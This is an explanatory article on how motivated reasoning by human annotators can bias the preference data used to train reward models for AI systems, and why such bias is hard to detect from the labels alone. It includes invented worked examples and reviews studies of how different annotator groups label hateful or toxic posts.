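# Diagnosing motivated judgments in human feedback data for AI training

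## Preference labels and the ways they can go wrong

Developers train AI systems on human feedback data, which are records of people's judgments about texts. A judgment may be a choice between two chatbot answers, a score for how harmful a message is, or a thumbs-up. Each recorded judgment is a label, and the person who makes it is an annotator, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user. Developers treat labels as information about the text, but some labels are motivated, meaning that they also lean towards what the annotator wants to believe, express or bring about, beyond the quality the task asks about. Motivated labels are hard to spot, mostly because people have many other reasons for choosing the same label.

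### From a choice to a score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the variants: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale with no tie, a rating from 1 to 5 for a single answer, and a thumbs up or down. Developers often reduce the finer scales to a binary choice before training. The preferred answer in a pair is not necessarily good, because the annotator only marked it as better than the other, and both may be wrong.

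Turning choices into numbers takes a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that goes with the textbook, derives it in two steps. Give each answer a positive strength, and let the chance that a judge picks A over B be A's share of the two strengths added together. Then write each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network. The result is

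P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1.1 gives 75%. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, r. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), which raises the score of each chosen answer relative to its rejected partner. If annotators split three to one on some kind of pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.1.

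The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point. No annotator checks the scores at this stage. If people's labels slightly favoured some kind of answer, training now rewards the chatbot for producing more of it.

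Lambert writes that outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models, and that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels record real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) maintain that human preferences remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

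### One label, six causes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rents. Answer A recommends a cap. It is short and warm, but its last paragraph says a study found that construction held up under a cap elsewhere, when the study found that construction fell. Answer B advises against a cap, is longer and drier, and reports the study correctly. The instructions tell annotators to choose the more helpful answer and to count factual errors heavily, and an annotator picks A.

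An honest mistake is a wrong label that comes from missing information, inattention or faulty reasoning, with no pull towards a desired answer. Such mistakes are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Factual errors seem especially easy to overlook. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that they affected annotators' overall scores far less than refusals to answer did, and the researchers suspected that people form a first impression and then judge the details in light of it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read, found that they reread the answer they chose more than the one they rejected. They seemed to be confirming their decision more than testing it, though the study found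 no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more.

An annotator may also prefer an answer that contains an error because she read everything, thought the error minor, and cares more about keeping current tenants in their homes than about future construction. This is a difference in values, and probably nothing has gone wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement from people's beliefs and experience as signal that developers should record. Differences in taste also count as signal, and they are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length,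 complexity or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. These shares for causes are rough because the researchers sorted small samples by hand. Their scheme also has no category for motive, so a disagreement caused by a wish to see one side win would have been recorded under another category, if at all.

Third, she may have taken "helpful" to mean something else. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read the word as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and another as actionable. If the user sounds like a worried tenant, A is the supportive answer. Better instructions would fix this, but not a difference in values. Asking her again would not reveal that she reads the word differently, because she would apply her own reading consistently.

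The annotator may never have thought about rent caps but had to choose an answer anyway. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Repeating items can catch cases like that. In a milder version, the annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. That opinion carries some information about what she cares about, but it may be different next week.

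She may also deliberately misreport, picking A although she knows B is better. Xu and Jurgens mention annotators who choose labels to maximise their pay, which doesn't push the system in any particular direction. Other annotators misreport to steer the system. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k annotators wants the trained system to suit their own preferences, and may answer as if they had different ones. A method is strategyproof if honest answers always serve an annotator at least as well as dishonest ones. Existing methods are not strategyproof, and with one of them a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver no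 more than 1/k of the available average benefit. To manipulate the result, an annotator has to understand how the method pools labels, which most paid annotators presumably do not.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People changed their decisions when they knew these would train an AI. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to instil desired behaviour. But according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, they never asked participants why they changed their decisions, and Kool acknowledges that the setting may just have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers.

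The remaining cause is a motivated belief. The annotator wants rent caps to work and sincerely thinks A is the better answer. She checked B closely but missed the error in A's last paragraph because she read it less critically. Her label is the same one an honest mistake would produce, since she misses the same error in both cases. If the error had been in B, however, a motivated annotator would probably have caught it, while a careless one would have missed it there too.

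### What psychologists mean by motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes two kinds of goal that a person can bring to a judgment. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Both goals affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they think most appropriate, and people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

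One of the experiments Kunda reviewed shows the mechanism fairly directly. People who had been persuaded that introversion was desirable recalled their own introverted behaviour faster and their extraverted behaviour more slowly. The effect had limits. In a related study, extraverts shifted their view of themselves under the same sort of persuasion but still rated themselves well above introverts on extraversion. Kunda concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that their search for that case was one-sided, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a term she took from earlier work. If she is right, an annotator who favours rent caps will struggle to convince herself that an incoherent answer supporting them is the better one, so motivated labels should cluster where two answers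 are close in quality or the evidence is unclear.

Accuracy goals can reduce bias, but their limits matter to anyone who hopes to remove it by paying people to be accurate. People who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the information. Wanting to be right also doesn't help people who have no better way to reason. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions let irrelevant details sway them more than others did.

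The two goals can also coexist. In another experiment, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date, remembered more about that person, and liked that person more. Careful work is therefore poor evidence that an annotator is impartial.

After thirty-five years, the effect itself looks solid. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers have replicated it across many topics and designs, but that nearly everything else about it is unsettled. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome could trigger it. Others hold that a wish matters only to the extent that it touches a person's identity or self-image, in which case a small cash bonus for one answer might have much less effect than a party label. The mental process is also in doubt.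 Selective memory, which is central to Kunda's account, is a small and variable effect when researchers pool the studies. Biased evaluation of evidence is better established, but it could mean that people apply different rules to unwelcome evidence, or merely that they examine it more closely.

The dispute most relevant to preference labels is whether motive influences judgments at all. People who want rent caps to work usually also believe they do, and that belief alone gives them a reason to distrust a study that contradicts it. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate belief from desire. Participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then graded the methods of a fictitious study, some without knowing its results. Belief and desire each contributed to the bias, but the beliefs may have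 grown out of the desires, or the other way round. There is also no agreement on what an unbiased judge would do. On a Bayesian view, it is reasonable to be harder on evidence that clashes with well-founded beliefs, while a stricter view holds that a study's quality does not depend on whether anyone likes its result. Hutmacher and colleagues think experiments cannot settle which standard is right. That seems correct, and it means that anyone who calls a label biased has already chosen a standard.

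### Sincere belief and knowing misreport

An annotator who sincerely believes in rent caps and one who lies to support them both produce motivated labels. Survey researchers have argued for years about how to tell such people apart. They call answers that are more partisan than the respondent's underlying perceptions "expressive responding." One explanation is that people knowingly say what helps their side. Another is "congenial inference," in which the respondent has no ready answer, works one out on the spot, and sincerely reaches a convenient one because their identity biases what they recall and how they weigh it.

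Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, explain why the difference matters in politics. Some scholars see knowing misreports as good news for democracy, because people who misstate their beliefs in a survey still hold the correct ones and can act on them. Similarly, an annotator who is lying has an accurate judgment that the right incentive might get her to report. A sincere annotator has no other judgment to report, so an incentive can only help by changing how she reads the next pair.

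### Random errors and shared pulls

Developers have long tolerated bad labels because random ones do limited damage. If 80% of annotators prefer B on some kind of pair, B leads by 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry score. Replacing a quarter of the labels with coin flips lowers B's share to 72.5% and its lead to 0.97, but B stays ahead. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score was 0.757 with 50% random labels and 0.532, close to chance, with entirely random labels. Reward models in the same paper were also robust to "systematic shift", but that was a change in how annotators used the rating scale, not a tendency to favour one side.

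When some annotators share a bias towards answer A, the pooled labels shift towards A. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out the algebra for bias caused by the strain of annotators' working conditions, and the same algebra applies to any shared bias. If a fraction f of the labels come from people whose chance of choosing A is higher by δ, the pooled chance of choosing A rises by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels carry a bias of 15 percentage points, an even contest becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model fits a score gap of 0.12 in A's favour. At the ideal end point of training, the odds of an A-type answer over a B-type answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/β), which is 3.3 when β is 0.1. All these inputs are made up, and the paper offers no direct evidence from real RLHF annotators, so the example shows only that a small bias can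 matter.

Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that annotators share. With 100 independent labels, chance moves a 50% share by about five percentage points either way, enough to hide a three-point bias. With 10,000 labels, chance moves the share by only about half a point, so the same bias looks like a reliable finding. Checking whether annotators agree with one another does not help much either, since people with the same bias agree.

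Motivated labels can cancel out if the pool contains equal numbers of equally keen supporters and opponents, so the make-up of the pool matters as much as how strongly labelers feel. Labelers can also share honest mistakes. If they all skim long answers, no amount of averaging will correct for the errors they miss. A lean in the pooled labels is therefore a reason to look for a motive, but it doesn't prove there is one.

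Researchers have four main ways to detect motivated judgments in preference labels. An identity contrast compares the labels that annotators with different group memberships or beliefs give to the same items. Neutral control items, similar in form and difficulty to the contested ones, show how an annotator judges when she has no stake, meaning nothing to gain or lose in money, standing or self-image from which answer wins. An experimenter can also change the stake while keeping the texts the same, and see whether the labels change. An accuracy incentive rewards correct answers whichever side they favour, and if an annotator's lean toward one side fades under it, she favoured that side only when doing so lost her no reward.

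## Why labels alone cannot reveal a motive

All four methods need information beyond the labels. A developer who has only the labels cannot tell which ones were motivated, however many there are, because an honest belief, a value and a motive can each shift a choice by the same amount in the same direction.

### A choice as a sum

The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its odds. If an annotator picks answer A 80% of the time, her odds are 4 to 1 and her log-odds are 1.39. Even odds give 0, and a negative number means that she favours B. The gap r(A) − r(B) that a reward model learns is the same quantity. For one annotator and one pair of answers, suppose that

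log-odds of choosing A = q + w + s/a

- q is her honest belief about quality: how strongly the evidence favours A on the standard in the instructions, as she would read it if she did not care which answer won.
- w is her value weight: how far her values and tastes favour A, for instance because she puts current tenants first.
- s is her stake in A winning. It is negative if she gains from B.
- a is the weight she puts on being right, including any pay for accuracy. It is always positive.

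The motive term, s/a, grows with the stake, s, and shrinks as the reward for accuracy, a, increases. Its form follows from the political scientist Andrew Little's model of belief in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, which assumes that people want their conclusions to be both plausible and pleasant. They therefore choose the conclusion with the highest a × log(plausibility) + appeal. With only two conclusions, A and B, they choose A when log(plausibility of A / plausibility of B) + s/a is above zero, where s is the extra appeal of A. With logistic random variation, that expression becomes the log-odds of choosing A. The value weight is not in Little's model and is added for preference labels.

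The same motive changes the probability of a label more when the choice is close. Adding a motive term of 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of choosing A to 73%, but raises a 5% chance to only about 12.5%. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can make a decent case for it.

An annotator's values are hard to separate from her stake in a claim. An annotator who cares about tenants, for example, has a stake in the claim that rent caps work. Her concern for tenants belongs in the answer if the instructions ask which policy she would rather see, but it is a bias if they ask which answer reports the evidence correctly.

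Here are four invented annotators who each choose A 80% of the time:

| Annotator | q | w | s/a | Chance of A without the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks A is better | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Thinks B is slightly better, but puts tenants first | −0.41 | 1.79 | 0 | 80% |
| Thinks A is slightly better, and wants it to win | 0.41 | 0 | 0.98 | 60% |
| Thinks B is slightly better, but badly wants A to win | −0.41 | 0 | 1.79 | 40% |

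All four annotators give a reward model the same score gap, 1.39, but a developer who wanted to remove motives would keep the first two annotators' preferences and reverse the last one's. More labels do not help, because adding any number to the motive term and subtracting it from q leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Extra labels only measure the sum of the two more precisely.

The same problem arises in decision theory even without bias. Suppose a fan prefers a bet that pays £10 if her team wins to one that pays £10 if it loses. She may expect a win, or she may think the match is even and enjoy money more after a win. Savage's 1954 theory, the standard way to infer probabilities from choices, rules out the second explanation by assuming that £10 is worth the same to her either way. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, argues that Savage's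 framework cannot recover a person's actual beliefs, and proposes one that can. But Karni's theory does not cover motivated annotators, because they do not update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the most general statement of the problem. A value learner observes a person's actions and tries to infer what she wants. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her planner p, which contains all her skill, ignorance and bias, turns R into behaviour. The result is her policy π, a complete list of what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The learner sees π and has to infer R without knowing p.

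Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof simply uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. A person could therefore want anything at all and be irrational in exactly the way that makes her act as she does. Watching her for longer would not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows π perfectly. Acting cautiously would not remove the risk either. Whatever the learner does, some reward function it cannot rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

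A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
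- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

Every explanation must carry enough information to reproduce π, and these three carry hardly anything else. A sensible explanation must also include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are therefore longer, and support this with informal arguments. But even without that conjecture, simplicity cannot single out the right explanation, because reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible pair leaves the behaviour identical and the program about as long. An explanation in which an annotator wants good answers and usually spots them is therefore no simpler than one in which she wants bad answers and usually fails to find them.

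The learner needs an assumption about what people want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Standard reward modelling already makes one. The Bradley–Terry formula treats annotators as noisily rational, so every consistent tendency in their choices counts as preference and only random variation counts as error. If people make the same mistake repeatedly, the model learns it as something they want.

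Researchers have tried several other assumptions. Evans and colleagues listed particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated their strength together with the person's preferences. This can work for the listed biases. Others treat apparent biases as a sensible way to save mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this wrongly assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals. They view more favorably a method that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Chan and colleagues later found that irrationality can even help a learner infer what someone wants if the learner models it correctly, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about how hard it is to know whether the model is correct.

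Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging by her cards, which suggest she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging by his confidence, which suggests he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented each. In practice, people would watch her play other hands, including some where she knew what Bob held. That works only because they already assume a lot about how people like Alice behave.

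The theorem also applies to experiments on annotators. An annotator's policy π covers what she does in every situation, including what she would do for a bonus, so paying her reveals another part of π. The experiment is informative only if the pay changes a and leaves q and w unchanged. This assumption is far weaker than perfect rationality and often reasonable, but the labels cannot confirm it.

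### Disagreement without a motive

Honest people can also produce the most common evidence of bias, a pattern in which two groups disagree and each favours the answer that suits it.

Suppose two annotators, Dana and Eli, read an answer citing a study that found a rent cap did no harm to construction. Beforehand, Dana thought it 80% likely that caps are harmless, and Eli thought it 20% likely. Both agree that such a finding is three times as likely if caps are harmless as if they are not, so by Bayes' rule each multiplies their odds by three. Dana's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%, and Eli's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. They read the same evidence in the same way and still disagree about whether the claim is probably true. Each moved by 1.10 in log-odds, so the gap between them stayed at 2.77.

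Their opinions of the study can also diverge, which matters more here because annotators usually judge quality. Suppose both start out 50% confident that the study is sound, and both assume that a sound study always gets the right result and an unsound one is right half the time. The result is what Dana would expect from a sound study, so she becomes 62% confident that this one is sound. Eli would expect a sound study to find the opposite, so his confidence falls to 29%. Neither cares how the question comes out, but in a dataset they would look like two partisans grading evidence by whether they liked its conclusion.

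In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) asked 1,500 Americans to judge real ballot propositions. Participants rated reasons about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the reasons agreed with their earlier view. An endorsement from their own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as far as a reason in favour did. Little and Nunnari do not treat either result as evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely thinks her party backs good policies would respond the same way.

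Random assignment alone does not show whether a motive caused a judgment. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticise the two usual experimental designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its result suits the participant's politics. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information. Both changes affect what participants want to conclude, but the first also affects how well the result fits their prior beliefs, and the second affects how far they trust the source. Randomisation shows that the change had an effect, but not whether it worked through the participants' motives or through these other factors.

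Annotators may also hold different beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it. Someone who trusts the car to steer perfectly should prefer the short road, and someone who doubts it should prefer the long one. In the paper's human study, priming people to think differently about the system's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount, and this change came through their beliefs, with no motive involved.

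None of this shows that motives are rare. Dana's 80% may come from years of wishful reading, in which case a motive had influenced her view before she saw the first item.

### Experiments that hold honest belief still

One way to isolate a motive is to give people evidence that has a correct response and measure how far they depart from it, but preference labels rarely have a correct response to compare against. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to it. This is evidence against the idea that cleverness makes political bias worse.

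Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people news from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. In one question, participants guessed the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read either that the true figure was above their guess or that it was below. This message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

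Thaler writes the log-odds of trusting the message as a sum of three terms: the prior log-odds, the weight of the evidence, and φ times the difference in how attractive the two possibilities are. φ measures the person's susceptibility to motive and is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks "above" and "below" are equally likely would expect either message equally often from either source, so the evidence term is zero. Stubbornness and a general tendency to underreact to evidence affect both messages equally, so they can't explain a difference in trust between them. If a participant still trusts one message more, only the motive term can explain it.

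Among 987 people who passed attention checks, those who preferred one of the two parties rated messages that suited it as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, the effect was significant for eight of the nine political topics, and it appeared again in a replication a year later. Near even odds, 9 points is about 0.36 in log-odds. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a $10 bonus. However, the design requires the experimenter to say in advance what each side wants to believe. Thaler assumed, for example, that Republicans would like the murder rate to be higher.

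This would be hard to run on chatbot answers, because they contain arguments and facts that teach an unbiased reader a lot. Little and Nunnari devised a test for such ordinary information. Someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same final belief whichever of two facts arrives first. But if a motive filters what people take in, the order should matter, because a motive that arrives after the information can no longer filter it.

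In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants learned which party backed a ballot proposition either before or after they read a reason for or against it. The order had no detectable effect. In their second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposition, and learned which side they were on either before or after reading four pieces of information. Those who had to argue for the proposition were more likely to vote for it than those who had to argue against it, by about 7 points if they learned their side after reading and nearly 12 points if they learned it before. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing does more than party loyalty to trigger motivated reasoning. Annotators mostly evaluate rather than argue, so the first study is probably the better guide to their behavior. But it used propositions with no strong party label, and the items that worry developers most tend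 to have one.

If a motive changes only what people believe beforehand, and not how they treat new information, they will respond to any sequence of evidence exactly as an honest person with the same prior would. Little and Nunnari call this kind of motive nearly impossible to detect by any design. They also consider it less harmful, because people with different priors eventually converge as information accumulates. But that convergence is little help to a developer, who collects each label after the annotator has read only two short answers.

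### What each test moves

Each test compares labels under two conditions, hoping that only the motive term differs between them.

| Test | Term it should move | What else it may move | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity contrast | s, by comparing people with different stakes | q and w, since groups differ in knowledge, priors and values | The groups would label alike if neither had a stake |
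| Neutral control items | s, by removing the stake | q and w, since the topic changes too | Any honest gap between the groups is equally large on both kinds of item |
| Changed stake | s, with the texts held fixed | q, if the change also tells annotators something about quality | The change carries no information about which answer is better |
| Accuracy incentive | a, by making correct answers pay | q through extra effort, and w if annotators set their values aside | Pay changes neither effort, nor values, nor the annotator's idea of what counts as correct |

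An identity contrast is the easiest of these tests to run, but it relies on the strongest assumption. Changing what annotators have at stake comes closest to varying the motive itself. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a valid test must vary the motive, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. For example, paying annotators a bonus for preferring one company's chatbot gives them a stake, but it may also suggest to them that the company's answers are weak.

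Comparing groups on both contested and neutral items requires weaker assumptions than comparing them on contested items alone. If two groups differ in some habit that affects every label, such as a taste for long answers, subtracting their gap on neutral items from their gap on contested items removes the habit's effect. The remaining difference is specific to the contested topic, but it could come from a motive, an honest belief or a value.

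### A worked example

Suppose tenants and landlords label two sets of answer pairs. In the contested set, answer 1 always favours rent caps. The neutral set is about recycling, and its answers match the contested ones in length, tone and difficulty. Some annotators receive flat pay, while others receive a bonus whenever their choice agrees with an expert fact-check. The percentages below are invented and show how often each group chose answer 1.

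| Items and pay | Tenants | Landlords | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, flat pay | 80% | 40% | 1.792 |
| Neutral, flat pay | 62% | 58% | 0.167 |
| Contested, accuracy pay | 72% | 48% | 1.025 |
| Neutral, accuracy pay | 62% | 58% | 0.167 |

Under flat pay, the gap on contested items exceeds the gap on neutral items by 1.62. Under accuracy pay the excess is 0.86, a fall of 47%. (In percentage points the excess goes from 36 to 20, a fall of 44%, so the choice of scale matters a little.)

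The fall could mean that some annotators had been knowingly favoring their own side and stopped when it cost them money. It could equally mean that they had been sincere, and that the bonus made them read unwelcome answers more fairly. Either change would shrink s/a, so we can't determine from these numbers which one occurred.

Accuracy pay might have changed the contested labels simply by making everyone more careful, but then the neutral labels would probably have changed too, and they did not. This argument holds only if the neutral answers contained errors as easy to miss as those in the contested answers. Annotators might also have guessed at what the experts believed, but then both groups should have moved in the same direction. Instead, tenants moved away from answer 1 and landlords moved towards it. Comparing directions would not work if the bonus had rewarded agreement with other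 annotators, because each group would then have had a reason to move towards the other whatever it believed.

The hardest explanation to exclude is that the bonus changed what tenants were being asked to judge. Tenants on flat pay may have preferred answer 1 because they care about tenants, and the instructions allowed them to judge on that basis. With a bonus for factual accuracy, they would leave that concern out. The fall would then measure w, and the developer would have paid people to stop reporting their values.

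The remaining 0.86 may reflect honest differences in what tenants and landlords have seen of the housing market, or differences in values that the bonus did not suppress. It may also reflect motives, since a finite bonus shrinks s/a without removing it. If the bonus doubled the weight on accuracy and changed nothing else, it halved the motive term, so motives originally accounted for 1.53 of the 1.62, or 94%. If it multiplied that weight by ten, motives accounted for 0.85, or 52%. As long as the bonus changed only the weight on accuracy, motives accounted for at least 47%, and the true share depends on how much annotators cared about the money. But if the bonus also suppressed differences in values, the share could be zero.

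Estimating even the 47% precisely takes a lot of data. With 200 labels behind each of the eight percentages, the fall of 0.77 in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.42, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. With 1,000 labels behind each, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.1. Both calculations treat every label as independent, but annotators label many items each, so the true uncertainty is larger.

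## Comparisons between groups of annotators

Comparing annotators by identity requires little more than a questionnaire alongside the labels, and researchers have done it many times. Most of these comparisons involve hateful or toxic posts, which often attack groups that only some of the annotators belong to. Fewer involve chatbot answers.

### Racist beliefs and racist posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), a family of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The researchers didn't define "offensive" or "racist" because they wanted the workers' own perceptions. The workers then filled in questionnaires about their politics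 and attitudes. One questionnaire, the racist beliefs scale, measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

Workers with more racist beliefs gave the anti-Black posts much lower ratings. The correlation between a worker's score on the racist beliefs scale and their average rating of the five posts was −0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism. Conservatives also gave lower ratings (−0.37 and −0.44), and people who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ones (0.45 and 0.53). Ratings differed much less by the worker's race. Black workers rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white workers 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Expressed as a correlation, the difference in offensiveness ratings is only about 0.10, partly because just 13% of the workers were Black.

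The results for the AAE posts were much weaker. Workers with more racist beliefs rated these posts as very slightly more racist (0.09), and none of the traits predicted how offensive workers found them. Black and white workers did not differ significantly on either rating.

A second study, with 173 workers and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary labelling. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post. Workers with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. On AAE posts, conservatives now gave clearly higher ratings than liberals for both offensiveness and racism, whereas in the first study they had been more lenient than liberals on anti-Black posts.

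Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of workers high in racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of workers low in them. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), both correlations are weak, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. If the difference is real, it might mean the detector had learned to give low scores to posts that the first group excuses.

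### Judging posts about one's own group

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had picked two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

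The average differences between pools were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest difference was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's. The control pool was slightly stricter than the African American pool on insults.

These averages hide disagreements that ran in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend specialised pools for comments that mention an identity. But some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. If individual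 ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five people from the same pool will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Comments that mention an identity are probably also harder to judge, so any two panels would disagree about them more often.

The researchers then trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a public test set, the classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels ranked a toxic text above a harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control pool's classifier and 71% for the African American pool's. On ordinary news comments the order was reversed, with 91% for the African American pool's classifier, 90% for the control pool's and 87% for the LGBTQ pool's. If belonging to a targeted group simply made people better judges of toxicity, both specialised pools' classifiers should have outperformed the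 control pool's more consistently, although the test sets' own labels came from general annotators.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima et al., 2025) examines whether people are more sensitive to hate aimed at their own group, using 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to social media posts. For each of 29 attributes, such as belonging to a particular religion or age group, it compares how annotators with and without the attribute labeled posts aimed at people who have it. The labels differed significantly for 16 attributes, at a fairly generous threshold (p < 0.1 after correction for the number of tests). In ten cases annotators flagged more hate against their own group than others did, and in six they flagged less.

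Most of these leans were mild. Giorgi and colleagues scored each one by subtracting the disagreements in one direction from those in the other and dividing by the total. Most scores were between -0.25 and 0.25, and a score of 0.25 means that 62.5% of disagreements went one way. The six groups that flagged less hate against themselves are hard to explain if annotators simply defend their own side.

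Two of the more striking results may reflect annotators' general strictness or leniency rather than their response to a particular target. Transgender women seemed especially sensitive to hate against gay people, and non-binary people seemed to play down hate against straight people. But when the researchers examined every combination of annotator and target, transgender women tended to flag more hate than other annotators in general, and non-binary people tended to flag less.

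### Labels on AI answers

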